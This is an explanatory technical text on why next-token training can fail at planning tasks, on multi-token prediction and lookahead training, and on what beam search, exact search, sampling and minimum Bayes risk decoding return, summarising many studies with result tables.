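Suppose there are 10 parents with 100 children each. A model that internally picks the parent first has to learn only 1,000 parent-child links. Next-token training makes a model unlikely to learn this strategy, because the parent is easy to predict once both children are visible. The model then has to learn which child can follow which, or about 10 × 100² = 100,000 pairs. Writing the parent first would remove the difficulty in this task, but no reordering of the tokens helps in the other three, which involve triangles, circles and lines in graphs.

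Nagarajan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a language model from Google, on these tasks. Adding the teacherless loss to the ordinary one raised the score on all four, and nearly fivefold on the family and triangle tasks. A transformer with 86 million parameters gained much less, or nothing. The models trained with only the ordinary loss mostly failed by repeating their training examples. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the problem as needing more data than should be necessary, unlike the complete failure on the path-star task, and expect the gap to shrink as the training set grows.

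Nagarajan and colleagues also tried putting a string of random characters in front of each training text and a new random string in front of each text to be generated. Even greedy decoding then produced varied output. Without the random strings, Gemma at ordinary temperatures wrote almost nothing that was both valid and new. The random string may help because it lets the model choose a plan before the first token, whereas with sampling at the output the model has to choose it piece by piece. The researchers say they do not yet understand the effect.

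The effect was much smaller on real text. In GPT-2 models fine-tuned to summarise news articles, the teacherless loss made the summaries slightly more varied at a given level of quality, but only for the larger models, and not consistently on both datasets.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Teacherless training is hard to optimise, as the zeros in the table suggest. Multi-token prediction is a milder alternative that leaves the true prefix visible but asks for more than the next token. The network gets k output layers, or heads. From the same prefix, the first head predicts the next token, the second head predicts the one after that, and so on. For a text of T tokens, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, write the loss as

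loss = −(1/T) Σₜ (1/k) Σₘ log Qₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ)

where m runs from 1 to k and Qₘ is the distribution from head m. With k = 1, this is ordinary next-token training.

Each head predicts its token without conditioning on the other heads' tokens, so multiplying their probabilities does not give the joint probability of the next k tokens. In the toy language whose texts are "ab", "ba" and "bb", a perfect first head assigns "a" a probability of 0.44, and a perfect second head, given the same empty prefix, assigns "a" a probability of 0.28. Multiplying these would give "aa" a probability of 0.12, although that text never occurs. Huang and colleagues avoid this by using only the first head to generate text. The chain rule then applies as usual, and the ideal first head is the same as in ordinary training. The other heads affect only what the shared part of the network learns during training.

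On the path-star graph above with k = 3, the three heads must predict 5, 1 and 8 when the answer so far is 7. The third head can copy 8 from the prompt, the second needs one lookup and the first needs two. So the extra heads supply the easier problems that ordinary training on this task lacks.

Huang and colleagues trained transformers with 16 million parameters on graphs with two arms and paths of five nodes. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50% no matter how many examples they used. Training the model to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with half a million examples. They then built a tree that branches at every node, so the model could no longer get the answer by copying arrows. Next-token training improved there with more data and larger models, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially when data or parameters were scarce. Multi-token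 prediction therefore has an advantage beyond blocking the copying shortcut.

They also tested two puzzles, Countdown and 3-SAT. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. 3-SAT is a restricted form of the satisfiability problem. The table gives accuracy by the number of tokens predicted at once.

| Puzzle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
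| Countdown | 60.3% | 60.4% | 63.2% | 62.1% | 62.8% | 63.2% | 64.9% |
| 3-SAT | 10.4% | 28.2% | 69.5% | 63.1% | 82.8% | 82.0% | 87.5% |

The gain is huge for 3-SAT and small for Countdown, so the value of extra heads depends heavily on the task.

### Why the extra head helps

Huang and colleagues prove how this works for a simplified transformer with two layers and a graph with two arms, each two steps long. One of their examples has the prompt 3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3. The first eight numbers are the arrows 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, and the last two are the goal, 0, and the start, 3. The model has to name the middle node, 6. It can do so in two steps:

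1. In the first layer, each position looks at the position just before it. The final 3 picks up the goal, 0. The 0 in the arrow 6→0 picks up 6.
2. In the second layer, the final position looks for the place in the list of arrows where the goal occurs, and reads off the 6 stored there.

The network can represent this solution under either kind of training. With a second head, the model must also predict the token after next, which is the goal. The goal is always just before the final position, so this part of the loss directly trains the first layer to look one position back. Once it does, the second layer only has to learn a simple matching problem.

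Next-token training gives the first layer no such direct signal. The error signal must pass through the second layer, which at the start of training averages over all positions equally. The right answer, 6, is somewhere in the list of arrows but never just before the final position. The first adjustments therefore train the first layer to attend less to the goal, which is the opposite of what the solution needs.

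The proof relies on strong simplifications. It assumes that the first layer is trained to completion and frozen before the second is trained, and that the extra head can read the first layer directly. However, Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in an ordinary eight-layer transformer on graphs with five arms.

Multi-token prediction can also do harm. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a very small linear model on two sequences, A C E and B D E. Predicting two tokens ahead strengthened the step from A to D, which never occurs in the data, because D leads to E just as C does. Rewarding the correct later token can therefore favour an invalid step towards it. An ideal next-token head would give that step no probability, but a network that shares its parameters among several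 predictions may not do so. Zhong and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the model's predicted internal states close to those it reaches on the real sequence, and report fewer such errors on street maps and artificial graphs.

### Looking ahead before each choice

Extra heads affect training but add no computation when the model generates text. *Thinking into the Future* describes latent lookahead training, which affects training and also adds computation during generation. At chosen points, the model feeds its internal state back into itself several times before committing to a token. Training teaches each resulting state to predict a different one of the next several true tokens. These states can all influence one another, so information about a later token can change the prediction of an earlier one.

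In a small Sudoku, for example, the first blank cell might take 1 or 3, while a later cell in the same row can take only 3. Anyone who fills the cells in order has to notice this before writing the first digit.

The table gives results for two-layer transformers trained from scratch. Pause tokens are meaningless tokens that give the model extra computation without training it to predict further ahead. In ProsQA, the model must identify which of two nodes a given node leads to.

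| Task | Next-token training | With pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| 7×7 mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

Making the network deeper was less effective. An ordinary 32-layer transformer solved 80% of the small Sudokus, while the two-layer model with 15 rounds of lookahead solved 89% using about as much computation. In another comparison, the repeated passes helped even when the model was not required to predict future tokens, and adding that requirement helped more, so the gains come partly from extra computation and partly from training to predict future tokens.

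### Do the gains hold outside toy tasks?

The evidence that multi-token prediction improves planning is limited. Huang and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-Next, Nemotron 3 and MiMo-V2-Flash among the large models trained with it, and cite earlier work in which it improved results on mathematics and code. Nagarajan and colleagues note that it can make models of about 300 million parameters worse. That developers use it is weak evidence of better planning, since the extra prediction heads can also make generation faster. A proper test would be to train two large models on the same data, one with the extra heads and one without, and compare them on tasks that do and do not need foresight.

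Latent lookahead did little for models already pretrained on ordinary text. Fine-tuning OLMo-2 1B with it changed accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 38.0% to 39.0% or 37.9%, depending on how many steps ahead the model looked. Qwen2.5 0.5B reached 47.0% at best, compared with 46.3% without it, and Sudoku did not improve. These differences are a point or less and come from single training runs. *Thinking into the Future* suggests that ordinary pretraining may already have taught the models some lookahead, though the skill may also be hard to add after pretraining.

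Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026), in *Soft Teacher Forcing*, blur the prefix while fine-tuning models on ordinary mathematics problems. They run the model over a correct solution, record its predictions at each position, and then train it on inputs that mix each true token with those predictions. This raised the accuracy of Gemma2-2B on GSM8K from 44.7% to 49.3%, averaged over five runs, and all seven models they tried improved by at least two points. Evidently, training on a fully revealed prefix is not always best. But blurring may simply prevent overfitting or prepare the model for its own mistakes. The solutions in these datasets also show the working before the answer, so they require less unwritten planning than a path-star problem.

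### Recognising the failure

The path-star task combines several features, and a task that has all of them deserves suspicion:

- An early token depends on something that comes later in the text, or on working that the text never shows.
- It takes several steps to get from the prompt to that token.
- The later tokens are easy to predict once the true earlier ones are visible.
- The training data contain few easier versions of the same problem.

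A puzzle book that prints only the solutions fits this description well if all its puzzles are about equally hard, but a worked solution that ends with the answer doesn't fit it.

Average loss can hide the failure, since guessing between two arms on a path of 20 nodes adds only 0.035 nats per token. A better test is to give the model the true prefix on new problems and measure its accuracy at each position separately. Typically, accuracy is at chance at one early position and near perfect afterwards.

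Bachmann and Nagarajan also supplied a randomly chosen first step and let the models continue. Except on the 20-arm graphs, the models followed that arm to its end at least 96% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. This confirms that they could copy arrows, but a model that plans well might do the same, because once it is on the wrong arm it has nowhere else to go. The test is therefore informative only when combined with the models' poor accuracy on the first step.

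The next check is to retrain the same network with the answer reversed or with the working written out first. If it succeeds, it can carry out the individual steps, and the original format kept it from learning to combine them. If the model is too large to retrain, one can compare its answers with and without written working, although a difference may also reflect the limit on how much a transformer can compute before producing a single token. More training data helps separate the remaining cases. Accuracy stayed at chance on the path-star task as the data grew, but it rose on Huang and colleagues' branching trees. This rise suggests that next-token training can teach such a task but uses examples inefficiently.

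## What beam search returns

Even if every next-token probability is exactly right, finding the most probable complete text can be infeasible. François Pachet and Pierre Roy prove this in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* by building a language model out of a satisfiability problem.

### Why the mode is hard to find

A model can be built from a logical formula with m variables, each true or false. The model first writes m random bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, which assign values to the variables. If these values satisfy the formula, the next token is always the end marker. If they don't, the model writes one of two filler tokens, with probability 1/2 each, and then the end marker. Every next-token probability is easy to compute because it requires at most checking one set of values against the formula.

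A text whose bits satisfy the formula has probability 2⁻ᵐ, and every other text has half that. Finding the most probable text therefore reveals whether the formula has a solution, because we can check that text for a filler token. This means that finding the most probable text is NP-hard, or at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

In the four-variable formula discussed earlier, 11 of the 16 assignments are solutions. The model built from it has 11 texts with probability 1/16 and ten with probability 1/32, so trying them all is easy. With 100 variables, trying them all is infeasible, and the probabilities don't help beam search choose which partial texts to keep, because all partial texts of the same length are equally probable until the last variable has a value. A beam of 100 therefore ends up with 100 arbitrary assignments.

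Conditioning on a future event is harder still. In this model, the probability that a text ends right after the m bits is the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ, or 11/16 in the example. Computing it means counting the solutions, which is #P-hard, and complexity theorists believe that counting solutions is harder than finding one. An exact sampler for texts of a fixed length needs probabilities like this at every step. The same difficulty arises when a line must have exactly twelve syllables, or when the text filling a gap must lead into a given sentence. Conditioning on the beginning of a text is easy, since the model continues from there.

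Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, reach a similar conclusion about the mode without relying on unproven assumptions. If a decoder can only get next-token probabilities from the model, it may have to examine almost every possible text, because one it has not examined could be more probable. Beam search examines far fewer, so it is not guaranteed to find the mode in general. But this is a worst-case result, and real models may be easier to search.

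### What exact search found

Finding the mode is easier for translation models. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the exact mode for each of 2,169 English news sentences that a transformer was translating into German. Adding a token can never make a text more probable, so once the search has one complete translation, it can discard every partial translation that is already less probable. They used the probability of ordinary beam search's translation as the first threshold and raised it whenever they found a more probable complete translation.

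*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) gives the example of a search that has found a complete translation with probability 1/5,000. Partial translations of the same length exclude one another, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and fewer than 5,000 of them can be more probable than the complete translation. This limit applies at every length, which keeps the search from growing exponentially. For one transformer, the search could usually find the mode by examining fewer than a million partial translations.

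The table gives Stahlberg and Byrne's results. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam, width 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the end marker. A beam of 100 took ten times as long as a beam of 10 and still failed to find the most probable translation 53.6% of the time. It also produced worse translations, because a wider beam finds more texts that are probable but too short. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that such systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors".

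In three other networks, the most probable output was empty for 26% to 48% of sentences, and a larger transformer had the lowest rate. In the original model, the most probable output was empty for nearly every sentence of more than 40 tokens.

Stahlberg and Byrne then tried restricting the length. Excluding translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence helped little, because many of the results were only slightly longer than that. Fixing the length exactly worked much better. On the 48% of sentences in this test, exact search scored 37.0 at the length of the beam's translation, the same as beam search, and 37.9 at the length of the human reference. So among translations of one suitable length, the most probable is usually good, and the problem is comparing translations of different lengths. Dividing the log-probability by the length also removed the bias towards short texts,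 but exact search then scored 36.4, slightly below ordinary beam search.

### Where the empty translations come from

A translation model can return empty translations even when its training data contains none. In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) removed every empty sentence from their English–German training data, but with a beam of 512 the model still returned empty translations for 52.5% of 200 German test sentences. They identified two causes.

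One possible cause of the empty translations is label smoothing, a common training technique that keeps a model from becoming overconfident. It trains the model towards a probability of, say, 0.9 for the correct token instead of 1, and spreads the remaining 0.1 over all the others. For German to English, this lowered the average log-probability of a token in the reference from −0.40 to −0.51. At those averages, the log-probability of a 20-word translation falls from −8.0 to −10.2. The empty translation scored −8.94 without smoothing and −9.41 with it, so it is less probable than the 20-word translation without smoothing but more probable with it. Smoothing can't be the main cause, though, because 43% of the translations were empty without it.

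The other cause is that every sentence ends with the same marker. The network represents this marker by a single vector, so some of the probability it learns for typical lengths carries over to lengths absent from the training data, including zero. When Shi, Xiao and Knight gave each length its own end marker, the share of empty translations fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. As expected, the effect was stronger where the length of a translation was harder to predict. Japanese–Chinese models, whose training data had more predictable lengths, produced at most 3% empty translations even with a shared marker.

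Kulikov and colleagues used their artificial languages to find out at which stage a system loses the most probable texts. They measured how far down a model's ranking one has to go to find all of the k most probable texts in the true distribution. For k = 1, if the most probable text in the language ranks 40th in the model, the measure is 40. Some of their languages had regular structure, some gave each text a random probability unrelated to the others, and some mixed the two, which they considered the most realistic.

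With 500,000 training texts, the mixed languages were the hardest. The training sample ranked some of the top texts too low, and the trained model ranked them even lower. Beam search with a width of 500 then missed some of the model's own top texts, but it found more of them than 500 distinct random samples did. With ten times as much training data, the beam recovered more of the true distribution's top texts than of the model's own. Search errors can therefore happen to bring the output closer to the truth, as they do in translation.

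### Whether the model or the mode is at fault

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that an empty mode mostly shows that the mode is the wrong output to look for, not that the model is badly wrong. MAP (maximum a posteriori) decoding means searching for the mode. They trained transformers to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, and drew 1,000 ancestral samples for every test sentence.

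The samples matched human translations reasonably well in length, vocabulary and word order, while beam search outputs were shorter and differed more from the human translations on nearly every measure. The models also spread probability very thinly across possible translations. On average, the 1,000 samples from the German–English models covered only 7 to 9% of the total probability on news text, and those for the other two languages covered less than 1% on text unlike the training data. For 42 to 87% of the test sentences, depending on the language pair and direction, all 1,000 samples were different.

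The beam search output was also rare. It appeared among the 1,000 samples for just under half of the German–English test sentences and for only 5 to 8% of those in the other language pairs. Between 3 and 33% of test sentences had at least one empty sample, but those sentences averaged only about 1.2 empty samples in 1,000. Someone who judged the model by its samples would therefore hardly notice the empty outputs that make exact search useless.

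Shi, Xiao and Knight's results instead suggest a model error, because their models gave probability to empty translations even though the training data contained none. The error is tiny, since a log-probability of −9.41 is about one chance in 12,000. Removing it and sharing the probability among the other translations would lower the loss on a sentence by less than 0.0001 nats, so the training objective barely penalizes it. But mode-seeking fails completely, returning the empty translation because each good translation is even less probable.

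A perfect model can have the same problem. Suppose one in 1,000 answers in the population is blank, perhaps because of a technical fault, and the rest are spread evenly over a million good answers. Each good answer has a probability of about one in a million, so the blank is about a thousand times as probable as any of them. A model that matches this population exactly has the blank as its mode, although 99.9% of its samples are good. A good answer would be the mode only if blanks were rarer than about one in a million.

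The most probable sequence can be unrepresentative even if the data contain no errors. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but its probability is only 6.5 × 10⁻²³, and almost every actual sequence has between 45 and 75 heads. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of decoding methods, reports that language models' most probable texts are often atypical too.

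Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's Not Dead Yet*, tested the idea that a rare bad text becomes the mode when there are many good answers. They found exact modes for five models, including three versions of LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model.

| Model | Task | Inputs with an empty mode |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | Chinese–English translation | 57.7% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned on stories | Completing a story | 28.7% |
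| LLaMA-7B | Following instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca (LLaMA trained to follow instructions) | Following instructions | 16.0% |
| Guanaco (LLaMA trained to chat) | Following instructions | 7.7% |

The translation model was more likely to have an empty mode for longer inputs, even though the probability of the empty text fell with input length. The probability of any one good translation must have fallen faster, which is expected because longer sentences can be translated in more ways. Similarly, among the instruction-following models, LLaMA's non-empty modes were mostly answers to factual questions with a single right answer, and the prompts that gave Alpaca and Guanaco empty modes were generally open-ended.

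If the idea is right, excluding the bad texts should uncover a good mode. For one headline about a bombing in Thailand, the translation model's overall mode was the empty text, with a log-probability of −7.91. Its most probable twelve-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", with a log-probability of −9.60. Nearly all the modes that Yoshida and colleagues found by fixing the length were fluent and relevant, provided there was room for a whole sentence. This search was practical only for texts of up to twelve tokens, and only with the translation and story models. Fixing the length would not have removed every fault in the LLaMA models, whose modes also included repetitions of the prompt and, for 46 of Alpaca's 1,000 prompts, a placeholder meaning "no output".

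These results support the argument that the number of good answers matters, but they don't show where the bad texts came from. Yoshida and colleagues emphasise contaminated training data, while the experiment with separate end markers shows that a network trained on clean data can have the same fault. In either case, an empty mode is poor evidence about the rest of the distribution.

The mode is also sometimes better than a sample. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a population of 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of being misspelled. A perfect model's samples contain ten misspellings on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. Its mode is spelled perfectly, because the correct spelling is the most probable choice for every word. Searching for the mode therefore removes errors that are common but varied. It is less effective than sampling at avoiding errors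 that are rare but always the same.

### Repetition in open-ended text

Beam search fails differently when the task is open-ended. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave GPT-2 Large the start of a news story about a herd of English-speaking unicorns. With a beam width of 32, the continuation soon got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. With a width of 64 or more, the model stopped immediately, as the translation models did.

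Holtzman and colleagues found that a language model gives a phrase a higher probability each time it is repeated. This held for the vast majority of phrases, even randomly chosen ones. Suppose each token in an established loop has a probability of 0.95. A hundred such tokens have a total loss of about 5 nats, while a hundred tokens of ordinary prose at a perplexity of 20 have a loss of about 300. The loop is therefore far more probable than any particular passage of such prose, even if the model would rarely enter it by sampling. In human writing, word probabilities go up and down instead of staying near 1 for so long.

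Some of this repetition comes from the training data. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) found a strong correlation, across five datasets, between repetition in the training text and in the generated text. Limiting what the model learns from repeated words during training substantially reduced repetition in its output. *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition* (2022) found that repetition fell as the beam grew wider in German–English translation, so more search doesn't always mean more repetition. Part of the reason may be that wider beams tend to give shorter translations, which leave less room for loops.

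Ancestral sampling avoided the loop but produced nonsense about the unicorns. Holtzman and colleagues blame the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together get too much probability. If unsuitable tokens have 0.5% of the probability at each step, a 200-token text has a 63% chance of containing at least one. They proposed nucleus sampling, which changes how many tokens it keeps depending on the context. Keeping a fixed number would admit bad tokens where the next word is nearly certain, or exclude good ones where many words would fit.

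### The objective that beam search implicitly serves

In translation, beam search works better than the exact search it is supposed to approximate, so it must favour something besides probability. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, tried to identify it by writing down an objective that beam search solves exactly. For greedy decoding, the objective is to find the text x with the highest value of

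log Q(x) − λ · Σₜ (uₜ − mₜ)²

Here uₜ is the surprisal of token t (its negative log probability), and mₜ is the surprisal of the most probable token at that point. With λ = 0, the solution is the mode. A larger λ penalizes departures from the most probable next token more heavily, and in the limit the solution is the greedy text. A version that scores sets of k texts gives beam search.

In the toy language with the texts ab, ba and bb, the mode is ab, with probability 0.44. Its first token, a, has a surprisal of 0.82, against 0.58 for b, so the penalty for ab is 0.24²λ ≈ 0.058λ. The other two texts have no penalty but a probability of 0.28 each. The text ab scores highest when λ is below about 7.8, and above that the greedy texts, ba and bb, score higher.

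This explains why narrow beams rarely return an empty translation. Ending a translation at the first token has a surprisal of around 9.4. If the most probable first word has a surprisal of 1, the penalty is 8.4²λ ≈ 71λ. A 20-word translation in which every token's surprisal is 0.3 above the minimum has a penalty of only 1.8λ. Beam search tends to miss texts whose total probability is high because one very surprising choice makes everything after it highly probable.

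Meister and colleagues connect this to the uniform information density hypothesis from cognitive science, which holds that people who can express the same content in several ways prefer to spread the information evenly. For example, the optional "that" in "the family that you cook for" signals the start of the clause before its content arrives. In their translation experiments, texts with more even surprisals had better BLEU scores. Exact search with a penalty for uneven surprisals did about as well as beam search, and the penalty also reduced the loss of quality from wide beams.

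The theorem about large λ nearly restates the algorithm, so the evidence for the hypothesis has to come from these experiments. They cover translation, where the source sentence determines the content. In open-ended writing, uniform surprisal doesn't indicate quality, because a repetitive loop has almost perfectly uniform surprisal, close to zero at every token.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Another approach is to stop comparing single texts by their probability. Minimum Bayes risk decoding picks the text that is most similar, on average, to everything else the model might write. With S samples y₁, …, y_S and a utility function u that measures how well a candidate h would serve if y were the right answer, it chooses the h with the highest value of

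(1/S) · Σₛ u(yₛ, h)

In the earlier population with one blank in 1,000 and a million good answers, suppose that two different good answers have a utility of 0.5 for each other because they share much of their wording. A text has a utility of 1 for itself, and the blank and any good answer have a utility of 0 for each other because they have nothing in common. The blank's expected utility is then 0.001, and that of any good answer is about 0.5, so this rule ranks the blank last even though it is the mode. Choosing the mode is the special case of the rule in which utility is 1 for an exact match and 0 for everything else.

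Eikema and Aziz tried it with 30 samples per sentence, using the same samples as candidates and as stand-ins for the right answer. The table shows METEOR scores, which also measure similarity to a human reference, on their test sentences, averaged over both directions of translation. The last column shows what the score would be if the best of the 30 samples were always chosen.

| Language paired with English | Beam search | One random sample | Minimum Bayes risk | Best of the 30 samples |
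|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 37.1 | 23.6 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| Nepali and Sinhala | 24.3 | 21.8 | 26.0 | 28.9 |

A single random sample is a poor translation, particularly in German, so matching the human distribution closely doesn't make each output good. Minimum Bayes risk closes most of the gap with beam search, and beats it on average when translating into Nepali and Sinhala, but not from them. The comparison is slightly biased towards minimum Bayes risk, because Eikema and Aziz used METEOR both to choose the translations and to score them. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it compares every candidate with every sample, which means 900 comparisons for 30 samples.

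### Beam search on large language models

The findings from older models partly hold for large general-purpose ones. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared many decoders on Llama-2-7B. The base model solved 17.2% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with beam search, 13.9% with greedy decoding and 13.0% with nucleus sampling. When it continued news articles, beam search scored 0.41 on MAUVE and nucleus sampling scored 0.95. The chat version's scores on news text were much closer, at 0.71 and 0.77 respectively. Its next-token distributions had much lower entropy and its output was less repetitive, so the choice of decoder mattered less.

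Beam search does badly on harder problems that need long written solutions. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested eight open models with up to 235 billion parameters on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Widening the beam left accuracy unchanged or lowered it, and DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B became much less accurate once the beam was wider than two. The table compares a beam of eight with a majority vote among eight sampled answers, which used a similar number of tokens.

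| Model | AIME 2024, beam | AIME 2024, vote | GPQA, beam | GPQA, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0% | 83.3% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 76.7% | 83.3% | 68.2% | 66.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73.3% | 80.0% | 71.7% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.3% | 90.0% | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 70.7% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so most of the gaps in those columns are between two and four problems. But the vote scored higher than beam search on AIME 2024 for all seven models that had results for both methods. The 50-point gap for Qwen3-235B is so much larger than the others that it may reflect something in the set-up, and Agarwal and colleagues describe their beam procedure in only one sentence.

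A majority vote is minimum Bayes risk decoding with a utility of 1 if two solutions have the same final answer and 0 otherwise. It adds up the probability of every solution that leads to an answer, while beam search looks for one probable solution. If an answer has a thousand derivations, each can be less probable than a single common mistake.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, offer another reason why wide beams can fail. They study beams whose units are whole reasoning steps, each about a paragraph long. Some score rates every candidate step, and the score is an imperfect guide to quality. The more wrong candidates there are, the more likely it is that one of them gets a high score by luck. If the noise in the scores has standard deviation σ, the best of n − 1 wrong candidates gets a bonus of roughly

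σ · √(2 · log(n − 1))

If the correct candidate's true quality is higher by Δ, the search stops being reliable when this bonus exceeds Δ, which happens at about n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²) candidates. With Δ equal to σ, the limit is between two and three candidates, so no search is worthwhile. With Δ equal to 2.33σ, the limit is 16, the number of candidates a beam of four produces in their design. The formula is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes only one candidate is correct and ignores that a beam keeps several.

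Dalal and colleagues tested two scores on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. One was the model's average log-probability per token, and the other came from a process reward model, a separate network trained to judge whether a step in a solution is correct. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the beam widened from one to four.

| Model | Scored by the model's own probability | Scored by a process reward model |
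|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | within 0.1 | +3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral-7B | −3.9 | +8.9 |

In these models, the probability of a line of reasoning is too poor an indicator of whether it is right. Beam search itself is not the obstacle, because both columns used the same search procedure. The experiment doesn't cover milder ways of favouring probable texts, such as sampling from the power distribution, which raises every whole-text probability to a power above 1.

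### Choosing a decoder by goal

Trauger and Tewari compare decoders under the assumption that the next-token probabilities have converged to the true ones. They call a decoder consistent with a goal if it then does as well as any method could. In the toy language, the best answer depends on the goal. The answer most likely to be entirely right is ab, which is right 44% of the time. The answer with the fewest wrong tokens on average is bb, because b is the more common token in both positions. It averages 0.72 wrong tokens, against 0.84 for ab. If the goal is to produce texts as varied as people's, no fixed answer works.

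For that last goal, Trauger and Tewari prove that the toy language result holds in general: ancestral sampling is always consistent, while beam search and other methods with a fixed output fail completely. Sampling at any temperature other than 1 is consistent only if the true distribution is uniform or puts all its probability on one output. When the goal is a correct answer, any randomness that can lead to a worse answer is a disadvantage. Beam search is consistent with that goal only if the beginning of the best answer stays in the beam at every step.

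The table extends their comparison to decoders and goals that they do not analyse, using the experiments above.

| Goal | Suitable decoder | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| A single best output that the input largely fixes, such as a translation | Beam search with a narrow beam | Short or empty texts if the beam is wide |
| An output close to most of the good answers | Minimum Bayes risk | High cost, and errors that the utility function overlooks |
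| Texts as frequent as in the model's distribution | Ancestral sampling | Occasional nonsense if the model is imperfect |
| Readable open-ended writing | Nucleus sampling | Loss of rare but legitimate wording |
| A correct final answer after long reasoning | Majority vote, or search guided by a trained checker | A common mistake that wins the vote or misleads the checker |

For translation and similar tasks, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, considers a beam of two to five usually sufficient.

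Looking further ahead before each choice is not a general remedy either. Trauger and Tewari analyse a decoder that repeatedly finds the most probable next K tokens and commits to the first few. They prove that a larger K is guaranteed to succeed wherever a smaller one does only if it covers the whole text. For any two shorter values of K, there are distributions on which only the smaller one finds the best answer.

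## Whether predicting one token requires looking further ahead

A decoder looks ahead because a token that is probable now may lead only to poor continuations. A correct next-token probability already allows for those continuations, because it is a sum over all of them:

P(next token | text so far) = Σ P(next token, continuation | text so far)

The sum covers every way the text could continue after that token. Suppose a sentence begins "From the bowl she took", and an article and a fruit come next. If the fruit will be "apple" with probability 0.3 and "pear" with probability 0.7, the article must be "an" with probability 0.3. If a third of that 0.3 belongs to "a green apple" instead of "an apple", the probability of "an" falls to 0.2.

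A model could get this right by learning how often "an" follows sentences like this one, without listing the continuations. But in an unfamiliar sentence, it would need some idea of which noun is coming.

Sampling continuations from the same model can't improve its estimate of the next token's probability. If a model wrongly gives "an" a probability of 0.05 and we sample 1,000 continuations, about 50 of them will start with "an", which gives the same wrong probability. Lookahead improves a prediction only if it brings in knowledge that the model had not used, for example if the network predicts the fruit well but doesn't use that prediction when choosing the article.

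### A dispute about internal search

Commenters in a 2020 online discussion debated whether OpenAI's GPT-3 would benefit from something like a beam search inside the network. John Maxwell had raised the possibility as a safety concern, because a network that learned a general search procedure for predicting text might also apply it elsewhere. One commenter objected that an optimal next-step predictor already accounts for possible futures, so lookahead cannot improve it. The commenter granted that computing the right probability in one pass might sometimes involve approximating a beam search.

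Maxwell replied that real predictors are not optimal during or after training. Training could therefore favour lookahead as one way to reduce the remaining error.

Nostalgebraist doubted that an internal beam search would improve predictions enough to justify the many parameters it would use, and compared text to the weather, where even the best possible forecast soon becomes useless as it reaches further ahead. The model's imagined continuation would soon diverge from the real one, because writers usually tell readers something they could not have guessed, and a model doesn't know for certain who is writing or for whom.

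Steven Byrnes thought that models look ahead very often, but without beam search. Choosing between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, and a writer needs some idea of how the sentence will continue. Byrnes suggested that a network does this with concepts that span many tokens, such as being in the middle of an idiom or heading towards a question. Maxwell regarded these as learned heuristics, which are less worrying than a general search procedure because they are harder to reuse for other purposes.

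The weather comparison is a good argument against predicting exact words far ahead, but a rougher prediction is often enough to help with the next word. A model that cannot predict the next twenty words may still predict that the sentence is probably a question, and that can change the probability of the next word.

*Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) tested a network that can attend to possible continuations before predicting the next token. The network outperformed ordinary transformers with more parameters on several tasks. On some of these tasks, the benefit may have come from the extra computation rather than the content of the continuations.

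### Converting whole-text scores into next-token scores

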